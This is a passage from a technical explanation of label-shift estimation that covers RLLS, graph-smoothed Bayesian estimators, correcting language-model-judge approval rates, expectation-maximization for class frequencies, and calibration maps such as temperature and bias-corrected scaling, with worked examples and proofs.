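The first term is small when θ accounts for the change in the predictions. The second penalizes large shifts, which keeps a nearly singular matrix from turning a small fluctuation into very large weights. The size of the penalty, Δ, is meant to reflect the noise in the confusion matrix, but Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that 1% of the theoretical value worked better, so Δ needs tuning in practice.

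Setting w = 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1, shrinks the result further. In the example, θ is (1.5, −0.375), and λ = 0.5 would give an estimated disease frequency of 0.35, halfway between the old frequency and the new one. A small λ makes sense when there are few target cases, the classifier is poor or the shift is likely to be mild. However, it also makes a large, real shift look smaller than it is.

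The error bound for RLLS improves on the one for BBSE. It doesn't require a minimum number of source cases, and its target term doesn't grow with the number of classes. It also depends on the size of the shift through ‖w − 1‖ rather than ‖w‖, so that part of the bound is zero when the class frequencies haven't changed.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, RLLS beat BBSE in every setting, with the largest gains when the shift was large or the samples were small. When the target sample and the shift were both large, its weight errors were about a tenth of the baselines'. In one MNIST experiment, the source sample had 1,000 cases, and five of the ten digits made up only 1% each. Training without weights gave the best accuracy with very few target cases, an intermediate λ was best with about 10 to 500, and the full weights were best with more than 1,000. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues caution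 that unweighted training sometimes beat both methods, so a better estimate of the weights doesn't guarantee a better classifier.

### Many classes with few examples each

The confusion matrix is hardest to measure when there are many classes. With 100 classes it has 10,000 entries, and a balanced validation set of 5,000 cases provides only 50 for each true class. Most possible confusions never occur in the sample, and those that do may occur only once or twice. RLLS limits the effect of this sampling noise, but it returns a single set of weights with no measure of their uncertainty.

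*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) addresses both problems by letting similar classes share information. The method first builds a graph linking classes whose names are close in a pretrained text model, such as cars and buses. It then estimates the target frequencies and the confusion matrix together. Its prior distribution favors similar frequencies for linked classes. It also assumes that, for any given true class, the classifier predicts linked classes at similar rates. The method produces a range of plausible frequencies for each class.

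Kimura tested the method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 5,000 validation cases and 10,000 target cases. The error, added over all classes, was 1.62 for BBSE, 0.92 for RLLS and 0.22 for the new method. After correction with the estimated frequencies, accuracy was 69.0% with BBSE, 71.2% with RLLS and 78.3% with the new method. These numbers need independent confirmation, because the same table lists an error of 2.10 for expectation-maximization, which always returns valid frequencies, and two sets of valid frequencies can differ by at most 2.

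The prior is also open to question, because looking alike on an X-ray is no reason to expect two diseases to become more common together. If only one of them causes an outbreak, the graph still pulls their estimated frequencies towards each other. Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong graph shrinks as the amount of data grows, but the method is intended for cases where data are scarce. Smoothing the confusion matrix seems easier to defend, since classifiers tend to mix up similar classes.

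### Rates measured by language-model judges

Rogan and Gladen's formula for screening tests is now also used to evaluate language models. Developers often have one model judge whether another model's answers are correct and report the share it approves, which is classify and count. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, it approves 60% of answers when only half are correct. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the judge's two rates on answers that people have also labelled, then applying the formula. Their confidence intervals include the uncertainty in those rates as well as in the share approved.

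Lee and colleagues tested this correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same comparisons, and in each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the human-labelled pairs to estimate its error rates. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on this benchmark for the correction to beat ignoring the judge and using the same number of human labels on the target data. The advantage of the correction is that the labels can come from an older dataset with different class frequencies.

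*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction at a larger scale. An automated judge classified 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews as similar or not. On labelled pairs, it had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its true-positive rate was 0.871 and its false-positive rate 0.032. If it calls 5% of the pairs in some group similar, the corrected share is 2.2%. But that figure depends on just three mistakes among the 94 dissimilar pairs. With five, the false-positive rate would have exceeded 5% and the corrected share would have been zero. Classifying 65,704 pairs does not reduce this uncertainty, so the two rates are also varied at random when the study's confidence intervals are computed.

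Another common correction takes the difference between the judge's approval rate and the true share of correct answers in the labelled set, then subtracts it from the judge's approval rate on the target set. Lee and colleagues show that this fails when the class frequencies change. Suppose the judge approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, and 25% of the labelled answers are correct. The judge approves 45% of the labelled answers, which is 20 points too many. If half of the target answers are correct, it approves 60% of them, and subtracting 20 points gives 40%. The formula based on the judge's two error rates gives the correct 50%.

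The algebra requires only that the estimator's denominator, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, isn't zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes no more than this, while *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the true-positive rate is the higher of the two. A small difference still makes the estimate unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

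The judge's error rates within each class must also stay the same. This assumption is slightly weaker than label shift, because the answers within a class may change as long as the error rates do not. But it can easily fail when developers reuse one set of human labels to evaluate several models. For example, a judge that tends to approve long answers will wrongly approve more answers from a wordy model than from a terse one. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring separate confusion matrices for short and long answers, which requires enough human labels for each.

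## Estimating the new frequencies by expectation-maximization

The confusion-matrix methods reduce the target data to a few counts or averages. Maximum likelihood instead uses every probability the classifier returns, and selects the class frequencies that make the observed target data most probable. Saerens and colleagues gave a simple way to find these frequencies with expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models when some data is missing, in this case the target labels. EM corrects the classifier's probabilities using an estimate of the new frequencies, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate, and repeats.

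### A likelihood without a model of the inputs

Let π_y be a candidate for the frequency of class y in the target. Under label shift, the target is a mixture of the same class distributions as the source, in the new proportions π_y. For N independent target cases, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(π) = Σ_i log Σ_y π_y · p_s(x_i|y).

As in the correction for known frequencies, Bayes' rule replaces the unknown p_s(x|y) with f_y(x) · p_s(x) / p_s(y), where f_y(x) is the classifier's probability for class y. The logarithm turns p_s(x) into a separate term that doesn't depend on π:

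ℓ(π) = Σ_i log Σ_y π_y · f_y(x_i) / p_s(y) + constant.

The formula needs only the classifier's outputs and the source frequencies. For a model used without training on the task, the source frequencies are the model's own implicit frequencies rather than those of a training set (*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, 2026).

In the three-score example, the score takes the place of x. Writing π for the frequency of the disease, a high score has a likelihood proportional to (0.75/0.20)π + (0.25/0.80)(1 − π), or 3.75π + 0.3125(1 − π). A low score gives 0.185π + 1.204(1 − π). A middle score gives exactly 1 whatever π is, so it has no influence on the estimate. In the target, 32.5% of cases score high and 37.5% score low. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

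0.325 / (π + 1/11) = 0.375 / (13/11 − π),

and the solution is π = 0.5, the true frequency. With two classes there is always just one such equation, and *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that solving it directly is more efficient than running EM. With more classes there is generally no closed-form solution, which is why EM is useful.

### The two steps

If someone had labelled the target cases, the maximum-likelihood estimate of each frequency would simply be the share of cases in that class. The first step of EM, the E-step, replaces each missing label with its probability under the current guess π^(s):

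r_i(y) = [π_y^(s) / p_s(y)] · f_y(x_i) / Σ_k [π_k^(s) / p_s(k)] · f_k(x_i).

This is the correction for known frequencies, with the guess in place of the true values.

The second step, the M-step, chooses the frequencies that maximize the expected log-likelihood of the completed data. The only part that depends on them is Σ_i Σ_y r_i(y) · log π_y. Since the frequencies must sum to one, a Lagrange multiplier λ gives the condition Σ_i r_i(y) / π_y = λ for every class. Multiplying by π_y and adding over the classes shows that λ = N, so

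π_y^(s+1) = (1/N) Σ_i r_i(y).

The new frequency of a class is the average of its corrected probabilities.

Repeating these steps can never lower the likelihood. To see why, write a_i(y) for f_y(x_i)/p_s(y). Because the logarithm is concave, every case satisfies

log Σ_y a_i(y) π_y ≥ Σ_y r_i(y) · log[a_i(y) π_y / r_i(y)],

with equality at the current guess. The M-step maximizes the right-hand side, summed over all cases, and the true log-likelihood must rise by at least as much.

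EM usually starts from the source frequencies. For the three-score test, the first few passes are:

| Pass | Frequency used | High | Middle | Low | New frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.037 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.848 | 0.318 | 0.067 | 0.396 |
| 3 | 0.396 | 0.887 | 0.396 | 0.092 | 0.442 |
| 4 | 0.442 | 0.905 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.467 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.500 | 0.133 | 0.500 |

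In the first pass all the weights are 1, so the new frequency is the plain average of the old probabilities, 0.318. This average is too low because each probability is still based on a prevalence of 0.20. In the second pass, updating the prevalence to 0.318 multiplies everyone's odds by 1.86. The probability for a high score rises from 0.750 to 0.848, and the average becomes 0.325 · 0.848 + 0.30 · 0.318 + 0.375 · 0.067 = 0.396.

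Stopping early therefore leaves the estimate too close to the source frequency. Near the solution, each pass in this example removes about 43% of the remaining error, and the estimate reaches 0.499 after ten passes. The fraction of the error that remains after each pass is the average of r(1 − r) divided by π(1 − π), where r is a case's corrected probability. This fraction measures how uncertain the class still is once the score is known. A perfect classifier leaves no uncertainty, so EM finishes in one pass. For the weak test with rates of 0.30 and 0.25 from the previous section, each pass near a frequency of 0.5 removes only 0.3% of the error. Successive estimates then barely differ long before EM has converged, so a loose stopping rule can end it far too soon.

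### What the full set of scores adds

For a classifier that returns only "positive" or "negative", maximum likelihood gives the same estimate as the confusion-matrix method, except that it returns 0 or 1 when that method would give a frequency below 0 or above 1. With more detailed outputs, maximum likelihood can be more precise. In the example with 1,000 target cases, its estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points if the source rates are known exactly, compared with 2.5 for the soft version of BBSE and 2.7 for the hard version.

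EM can also recover the true frequencies in some cases where label shift doesn't fully hold and the confusion-matrix method fails. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* proves that, for two classes and a whole population, EM does so whenever the ratio p(x|1)/p(x|0) stays the same for every input, even if both distributions change. Suppose a sharper scanner makes middle scores rarer. Positives now score high, middle and low in 72%, 16% and 12% of cases, and negatives in 6%, 16% and 78%. A high score is still 12 times as common among positives as among negatives, and the other two ratios are also unchanged. If half of the target is positive, 39% of cases score high. EM still returns 0.5, but the hard confusion-matrix method, which relies on the old rates, returns (0.39 − 0.05)/0.55 = 0.62. A real scanner would rarely preserve the ratios exactly.

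When the assumption fails more badly, EM still returns frequency estimates. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), du Plessis and Sugiyama showed that EM also follows from minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the target inputs and a mixture of the source classes. So if no mixture fits the target, EM converges to the closest one, and the estimates look as plausible as they would if the assumption held.

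### Local maxima and uniqueness

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, although they never saw this happen. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that every local maximum of this likelihood is also a global maximum. The log-likelihood is concave because it is a sum of logarithms of functions that are linear in the frequencies. The allowed frequencies, which are non-negative and add up to one, form a convex set, and any local maximum of a concave function on such a set is global. Alexandari and colleagues also show that the log-likelihood has an upper bound if every class occurs in the source, and that EM converges to a global maximum.

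Other optimizers can therefore find the same maximum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* reports that EM converged faster than gradient ascent and gave similar results.

The one exception concerns the starting point. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) note in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that EM does not move if the current guess assigns every case to a single class. This doesn't contradict the proof, because such a point need not be a maximum. EM updates each frequency by multiplication, so one that starts at zero remains at zero. Starting with a positive frequency for every class avoids this problem.

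A zero probability from the classifier itself is harder to fix. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* gives the example of a system that first narrows the labels to a shortlist. If the shortlist omits the correct label, correcting the frequencies can't restore it.

Concavity doesn't guarantee that only one set of frequencies reaches the maximum. For that, it is enough that every possible change in the frequencies alters the likelihood of at least one target case. In symbols, there must be no nonzero d with Σ_y d_y = 0 such that

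Σ_y d_y · f_y(x_i) / p_s(y) = 0 for every target case i.

With two classes, the likelihood has a unique maximum if at least one case's predicted probability differs from the source frequency. If every case's probability equaled the source frequency, the likelihood would be flat and EM would return its starting value.

The four-class classifier from the previous section fails this condition if it returns only its predicted class, so EM's result depends on where it starts. The classifier's full probabilities may distinguish the populations that BBSE couldn't, because two cases with the same predicted class can have different probability vectors.

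### The first experiments

Saerens and colleagues tested EM in the same experiment as the correction with known frequencies, using the artificial two-class dataset Ringnorm. The table shows averages over the ten runs, with the frequency of the first class on the left and the share of correct classifications on the right.

| True frequency | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy with EM | Accuracy with true frequencies |
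|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM's estimates were closer to the truth than the confusion-matrix estimates at all nine frequencies tested, and EM took at most five passes. Both methods erred towards 50%, the frequency in the training set. The better estimates hardly affected accuracy. At a true frequency of 10%, correcting with the confusion-matrix estimate gave 93.1% accuracy, half a point less than correcting with EM's.

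The comparison put the confusion-matrix method at somewhat of a disadvantage. Saerens and colleagues measured the matrix on the training data, so the method probably corrected for too few mistakes. They also hadn't calibrated the network's probabilities on separate data, which put EM at a disadvantage too.

Saerens and colleagues also tested a worse network by cutting its training set from 1,000 cases to 100. The average difference between its probabilities and the best possible ones rose from about 0.11 to 0.20. When the true frequency was 20%, EM overestimated it by an average of 3.3 percentage points across all these conditions, and the confusion matrix method overestimated it by 6.6. Cutting the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 made little difference to the average estimates, but each average covers ten runs, so it doesn't show how far off the estimate from a single small sample can be.

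On three medical datasets, with 50 training cases per class and a true frequency of 20%, EM estimated 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders. Estimates from the confusion matrix were further off for diabetes (31.3%) and breast cancer (26.2%) but closer for liver disorders (21.5%). Correcting the network with EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer, where accuracy was already high.

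The method grew out of work on labelling land cover in satellite images, where class frequencies vary from one map to the next. Saerens and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 200 pixels from each of 11 classes and applied it to the other 1.44 million pixels of the same image. The true frequencies ranged from 29.7% for cultivated soil to 0.1% for coniferous forest. EM converged after five passes, and its estimates for the four most common classes were within about two percentage points of the true values. Adjusting the classifier with the estimated frequencies reduced the error rate from 33.6% to 27.8%, compared with 27.5% when using the true frequencies.

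Despite the improvement, the error rate rose for the rare classes. For road networks, which cover 0.7% of the image, it rose from 32.2% to 75.9%. Adjusting with the true frequencies raised it even further, to 85.0%, so this happens even when the adjustment is correct. If a pixel could be either a road or part of a town, "town" is usually the better guess when towns are much more common. But someone using the map to find roads should lower the threshold for roads instead of choosing the most probable class everywhere.

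### Testing whether the frequencies have changed

The same likelihood provides a test for a change in class frequencies. Saerens and colleagues compare its value at the EM estimate with its value at the source frequencies. At the source frequencies, the sum inside each logarithm is Σ_y f_y(x_i) = 1, so those terms vanish and the test statistic becomes

2 Σ_i log Σ_y ŵ(y) · f_y(x_i),

where ŵ(y) is the estimated class weight. If the frequencies haven't changed and the target sample is large, this approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of classes. For the three-score test, 40 target cases with 13 high, 12 middle and 15 low scores give a statistic of 7.5. The 1% threshold for two classes is 6.6, so even this small sample would be evidence of a change.

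In the Ringnorm experiment, the test detected the change in all 80 runs that had one and raised no false alarms in the other ten, though ten runs are too few to establish its false alarm rate. Saerens and colleagues recommend correcting only after a significant result, because an unnecessary correction can reduce accuracy, although in their experiment it did so by only 0.1 points. The test may also miss a real shift when the sample is small, so a result that isn't significant is weak evidence that the old frequencies still apply.

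Miscalibration can trigger the test for label shift even when nothing has changed. Suppose the three-score test returns 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05 instead of the correct 0.75, 0.20 and 0.037, and the target population is identical to the source. The average probability is 0.245, although only 20% of cases are positive. EM's estimate of the positive rate moves to that average in its first pass and ends at 0.33. With 1,000 cases in the expected proportions, the test statistic is about 34, far above the threshold, and more target data would make a false alarm even more certain.

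Alexandari and colleagues prove that, in general, with no shift and unlimited data, EM stays at the source frequencies exactly when these equal the classifier's average probabilities on the source. If the source frequency in the example were set to 0.245, EM would stay there. An overconfident classifier whose average probabilities match the source frequencies doesn't cause EM to estimate a shift when there is none, but it can still distort the estimate after a real shift.

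The test also treats the source frequencies as exact. A frequency of 20% measured on 1,000 labelled cases has a standard error of 1.3 points. With 100,000 target cases, an error of that size is enough to produce a significant result even if the class frequencies have not changed.

### When EM makes things worse

The 2002 paper on the method tested only two-class problems. In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) tested it on problems with many more classes. They drew training and test sets of 1,000 stories, with random class frequencies, from about 518,000 Reuters news stories, each belonging to one of 37 topics. They calibrated the support vector machines every time, since these always needed it, and ran logistic regression, naive Bayes and random forests both with and without calibration.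 The experiments totalled 143,500 runs.

With two classes, EM reduced the error in the estimated frequencies by 43.5% on average compared with classify and count when the classifiers were calibrated, but increased it by 72.7% when they were not. Saerens and colleagues stated in 2002 that the probabilities must be reasonably accurate, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that later work rarely mentions this assumption.

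With more classes, calibration was no longer enough. The table shows how EM changed the errors of the calibrated classifiers. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so an increase means they got worse.

| Classes | Error in the frequencies | Brier score | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −43.5% | −28.4% | 17 |
| 5 | +12.7% | −6.4% | 36 |
| 10 | +50.4% | +28.2% | 113 |
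| 20 | +133.4% | +57.0% | 267 |
| 37 | +251.0% | +72.2% | 415 |

Some of these percentages are large because the original errors were small. With 37 classes, the frequency error rose from 0.022 to 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the estimates clearly got worse, and in a consistent way, with EM pushing most of the 37 frequencies close to zero. In 9% of the runs with calibrated classifiers and 37 classes, EM still hadn't converged after 1,000 passes.

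EM did better when the shift was large, as expected, because a small shift leaves little error to remove but the estimate is just as noisy. Esuli and colleagues recommend using EM only if the classifier is calibrated, there are no more than about five classes, and the shift is large enough.

The limit of five classes is probably too general. The likelihood itself must have been misleading in the failed cases, because it is concave and EM therefore doesn't get stuck at a poor local maximum. With 37 classes, a training set of 1,000 stories has only 27 per class on average, and because the frequencies were random, about three classes in a typical training set would have had fewer than five. That is too few to calibrate a class, and EM then magnifies the errors in the class's probabilities by dividing them by a tiny source frequency. In the satellite study, EM came close to the best possible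 result with 11 classes, but it had 200 training pixels for each class and more than a million target pixels. Alexandari and colleagues also got good estimates with 100 classes after calibrating neural networks on thousands of held-out images.

Other evaluations of EM have also been more favorable. *QuaPy* (2021), which describes a software library for estimating class frequencies, ranks EM among the most effective methods in many experiments. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* still counts both EM and the confusion-matrix methods as state of the art.

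Saerens and Decaestecker acknowledge that EM sometimes exaggerates the adjustment, and they tentatively suggest that stopping early might help. This would keep the estimate closer to the source frequencies, much like the shrinkage in RLLS. But the same number of passes brings the estimate almost to the maximum with a good classifier and barely moves it with a weak one, so the amount of shrinkage would depend on the classifier as well as the number of passes. Stopping early also wouldn't fix the faulty probabilities, which are used in the final correction even if the estimated frequencies are right.

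## Calibrating the classifier before the estimate

EM uses the classifier's probabilities without checking them against labels, so errors in those probabilities carry over into the estimated class frequencies. Confusion-matrix methods avoid this by measuring the classifier's mistakes on labelled source data. Calibrating the classifier on the same data before running EM can make EM's estimates more accurate, but some calibration methods help much more than others.

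### How overconfidence distorts the estimate

Garg and colleagues give an example that can be solved by hand. Two classes are equally common in the source. Inputs from each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with mean 1 for class 0 and mean −1 for class 1. The classifier uses only the sign of the input x. If x is positive, it assigns probability 1 − c to class 0 and c to class 1. If x is negative, it swaps the two probabilities.

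In each class, 15.9% of inputs fall on the wrong side of zero, so the true error rate is a = 0.159. The classifier is canonically calibrated if it outputs c = 0.159. Suppose it is overconfident and outputs c = 0.05.

Let q be the frequency of class 0 in the target. The share of target cases with a positive x is then

u = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − 2a)q.

For a candidate frequency π, the average log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

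u · log[c + (1 − 2c)π] + (1 − u) · log[1 − c − (1 − 2c)π].

This is largest when the first bracket equals u, which gives π̂ = (u − c)/(1 − 2c). The confusion-matrix method would give (u − a)/(1 − 2a), which equals q. EM's formula is the same, except that it has the error rate the classifier reports where the other has the error rate measured on labelled data. Substituting the expression for u gives EM's error:

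π̂ − q = (1 − 2q)(a − c)/(1 − 2c).

(The formula printed in the paper appears to swap the two classes, so it gives different numbers.)

If class 0 makes up 90% of the target, the error is −0.8 · 0.109/0.9 = −0.097, and EM estimates 0.803. With 1,000 target cases, the estimate has a standard error of only 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from about 77% to 83%, well below the true 90%. More target data would only narrow the interval. An underconfident classifier errs in the other direction. With c = 0.25, the formula gives 1.05, so EM would return 1.

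The error is proportional to 1 − 2q, so it is zero when the class frequencies haven't changed. Checking EM on unshifted data would therefore not reveal any problem with this classifier.

The overconfidence also makes the final correction too small. Among target cases with a negative x, 63% belong to class 0, but the classifier reports a probability of 0.05 for that class. Correcting this gives 0.18 with EM's estimate of the class frequencies and only 0.32 with the exact frequencies.

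### Four calibration maps

Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained network as it is and fits a simple function, or map, to its outputs. A network produces a raw score z_i for each class i, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities proportional to exp(z_i). Alexandari and colleagues compare four maps, two of which they introduced themselves (NBVS and BCTS). For k classes, they are:

| Map | Probability of class i is proportional to | Parameters |
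|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (TS) | exp(z_i / T) | 1 |
| No-bias vector scaling (NBVS) | exp(W_i · z_i) | k |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) | exp(z_i / T + b_i) | k + 1 |
| Vector scaling (VS) | exp(W_i · z_i + b_i) | 2k |

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme, but neither changes which class is most probable. Each bias b_i makes class i more or less probable across all cases, so it can change the predicted class. Adding the same number to every bias has no effect, which leaves BCTS with k free parameters and VS with 2k − 1. With two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling, an older method that fits a logistic regression to a classifier's score.

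All four are fitted by minimizing the log loss on held-out source data,

−Σ_i log f_{y_i}(x_i),

where f_{y_i}(x_i) is the calibrated probability of the true class of case i. The training data won't do here either, because a network's overconfidence doesn't show on examples it has memorized.

If a classifier returns only probabilities, their logarithms can replace the raw scores. This substitution doesn't affect TS or BCTS, because the logarithms differ from the raw scores by the same amount for every class, and that amount cancels. VS and NBVS multiply that amount by a different W_i for each class, so the fitted map can differ.

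The biases correct an error that is common in practice. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, consider a network whose training data had different class frequencies from the labelled data used for calibration. If its probabilities are otherwise right, it needs only the biases described earlier for known class frequencies, and no temperature can replace them. Suppose someone had trained the three-score test on equal numbers of positives and negatives. A middle score would then have a probability of 0.5, although the true rate in the source is 0.20. A probability of 0.5 means that the two classes have equal raw scores, and dividing both by the same temperature leaves them equal.

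Fitting biases alone may not be enough. On CIFAR-10, Solomon and colleagues used full vector scaling because the network's probabilities were wrong even without a change in class frequencies.

### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling became popular because it does well on the usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts cases into M bins by their largest probability and compares the average of that probability with the share of correct predictions in each bin:

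ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in bin m. This is a check of pooled top-label calibration, so errors for different classes can cancel.

For example, suppose a network predicts class A for half of all source cases and class B for the other half, always with a probability of 0.99. It is correct on 90% of the cases it calls A and 70% of those it calls B. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is 0.19. The best temperature is about 3.3, which lowers every 0.99 to 0.80 and the ECE to zero. But class A makes up 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 60% of the source cases, while the average predicted probability of A after scaling is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 50%.

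BCTS fixes this completely. A temperature of about 3.0 and a bias that adds 0.67 to the log-odds of class A give the correct probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for that class.

This follows from how the maps are fitted. At the minimum of the log loss, its derivative with respect to each bias b_j is zero, which means

Σ_i f_j(x_i) = number of held-out cases in class j.

After fitting BCTS or VS, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the held-out data. Fitting a temperature alone imposes only one condition, on a sum over all the classes, so too much probability for one class can offset too little for another. Fitting NBVS imposes a condition for each class, but these conditions involve the raw scores and don't make the averages match the class shares.

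Alexandari and colleagues measured this mismatch on new CIFAR-10 images from the source distribution and found it significantly larger for TS and NBVS than for the two maps with biases. The difference barely showed in the ECE. With 8,000 held-out images, TS lowered the ECE from 2.7% to 1.0%, and BCTS lowered it to 0.9%. The log loss fell from 0.299 to 0.292 with TS but to 0.272 with BCTS, so TS achieved only about a quarter of BCTS's improvement in log loss, compared with almost all of its improvement in ECE. They also found that log loss better predicted how much a map would help after a shift, which makes it the better measure for choosing one.

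EM can amplify a modest mismatch between the classifier's average prediction and the source class frequencies. Suppose we apply EM to the temperature-scaled network on a target identical to the source, using the counted source frequencies of 0.6 for class A and 0.4 for the other class. The first pass returns the network's average prediction for class A, 0.5. The second pass adjusts for this apparent drop from 0.6 by lowering the probability of class A for every case, so the average falls to 0.435. The third pass gives 0.393, and the estimate eventually settles at 0.30, which turns a 10-point mismatch into a 30-point error even though the population hasn't changed.

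The error grows more when the classifier is less certain about individual cases, because each pass then carries over more of the previous change. Alexandari and colleagues conjecture that dividing by small source frequencies also magnifies the error. For example, if a class makes up 1% of the source but the classifier gives it an average probability of 2%, its weight doubles after one pass.

### Taking the source frequencies from the predictions

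The second safeguard is to take the source frequencies from the average predictions, as Alexandari and colleagues do. In the example, this makes them both 0.5, and EM's estimate stays at those values.

The reason is their lemma about EM without a shift, mentioned earlier. If s_y is the source frequency that EM uses for class y, then with unlimited data EM converges to these frequencies if and only if

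s_y = E_s[f_y(x)] for every class y,

where E_s denotes the average over the source.

The proof takes one pass of EM. Starting from s_y, every class weight is 1, so the E-step leaves each probability f_y(x) unchanged. The M-step averages these probabilities and returns E_s[f_y(x)]. If this equals s_y for every class, EM has already converged. Otherwise, EM moves away from s_y and can't return to it, because every pass that changes the estimate strictly raises the likelihood.

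The starting point doesn't matter much. When the condition holds, the slope of the average log-likelihood at s is E_s[f_y(x)]/s_y = 1 for every class, so moving frequency from one class to another doesn't change the average log-likelihood to first order. Since the log-likelihood is concave, s is a global maximum.

With this choice, the class weights are more reliable than the frequencies. In the example, EM estimates the wrong frequency for class A, 0.5, but the weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1 is correct. Multiplying the weight by the counted source frequency gives a corrected frequency of 0.6. Frequencies calculated this way need rescaling if they don't sum to one.

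Using average predictions instead of counted labels for the source frequencies matters most when the calibration map has no bias terms. Alexandari and colleagues tested both choices on retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease, changing the healthy share from 73% in the source data to 50% or 90%. After temperature scaling, correcting with counted frequencies lowered accuracy by about 65 points at the 50% share and 92 points at the 90% share. Correcting with average predictions raised it by about 2 points at both. With BCTS and VS, the median gains were the same for either choice, as expected, because the fitted biases make the two sets of frequencies agree.

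*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports the opposite for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where counting labels gave smaller errors in the weights when the classifier was uncalibrated or had one of the simpler maps. This may be because the classes in these datasets are about equally common, so there are no tiny source frequencies to divide by. The lemma also covers only the case where the class frequencies have not changed. If class A falls to 20% of the target in the two-class example, its true weight is 0.33, but EM gives 0.17 with average predictions and zero with counted labels. Average predictions do better here, but the remedy is to fit a map with biases.

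### When the estimate converges to the truth

Garg and colleagues prove that EM finds the true class weights under two conditions, provided that label shift holds and the source contains every class. The classifier must be canonically calibrated on the source, and its soft confusion matrix,

C_ij = E_s[f_i(x) · 1(y = j)],

must be invertible. Here 1(y = j) is 1 for cases in class j and 0 for all others. The true weights are then the only maximum of the expected log-likelihood, and the estimate from m target cases converges to them as m grows.

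The argument uses the classifier's output in place of the input, as in the proof that canonical calibration is enough for the correction. If the classifier is canonically calibrated, EM maximizes the correct likelihood for the outputs. With unlimited data, that likelihood is largest when the weights reproduce the distribution of outputs in the target, as the true weights do.

It remains to show that no other weights do. Suppose another set of weights, differing from the true ones by d, gives the same distribution. Then Σ_y d_y f_y(x) must be zero for practically every source case. Canonical calibration also allows 1(y = j) to be replaced by f_j(x) in the definition of C, so C_ij = E_s[f_i(x) · f_j(x)] and

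Σ_ij d_i C_ij d_j = E_s[(Σ_y d_y f_y(x))²] = 0.

If C is invertible, this is possible only when d is zero.

The matrix isn't invertible if, for example, a classifier always gives viral pneumonia twice the probability of bacterial pneumonia. Its probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, but they contain no information about whether the balance between the two has changed. The soft version of BBSE needs the same matrix to be invertible, so calibration doesn't let EM solve problems that BBSE can't.

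*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* states that EM requires "complete calibration", which it defines as the classifier's outputs equaling the true class probabilities given the full input. The three-score test shows that this condition is stricter than necessary.

Real classifiers are never perfectly calibrated, so Garg and colleagues also bound the error. Let ε(f) be the root mean squared difference between the classifier's probability vector and the true class rates among source cases that receive the same vector. Let w_f be the weights that EM would find with this classifier and unlimited target data. The distance from the estimated weights ŵ to the true weights w is then at most the sum of two parts:

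‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ ‖ŵ − w_f‖ + ‖w_f − w‖.

With high probability, the first part of the error is at most A/(σ√m) and the second is at most B · ε(f)/σ, for some constants A and B. Both bounds assume that the likelihood of a target case never gets too close to zero. Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of averages of f_i(x) · f_j(x) over the target. When the classifier barely distinguishes some of the classes, σ is small and both bounds grow.

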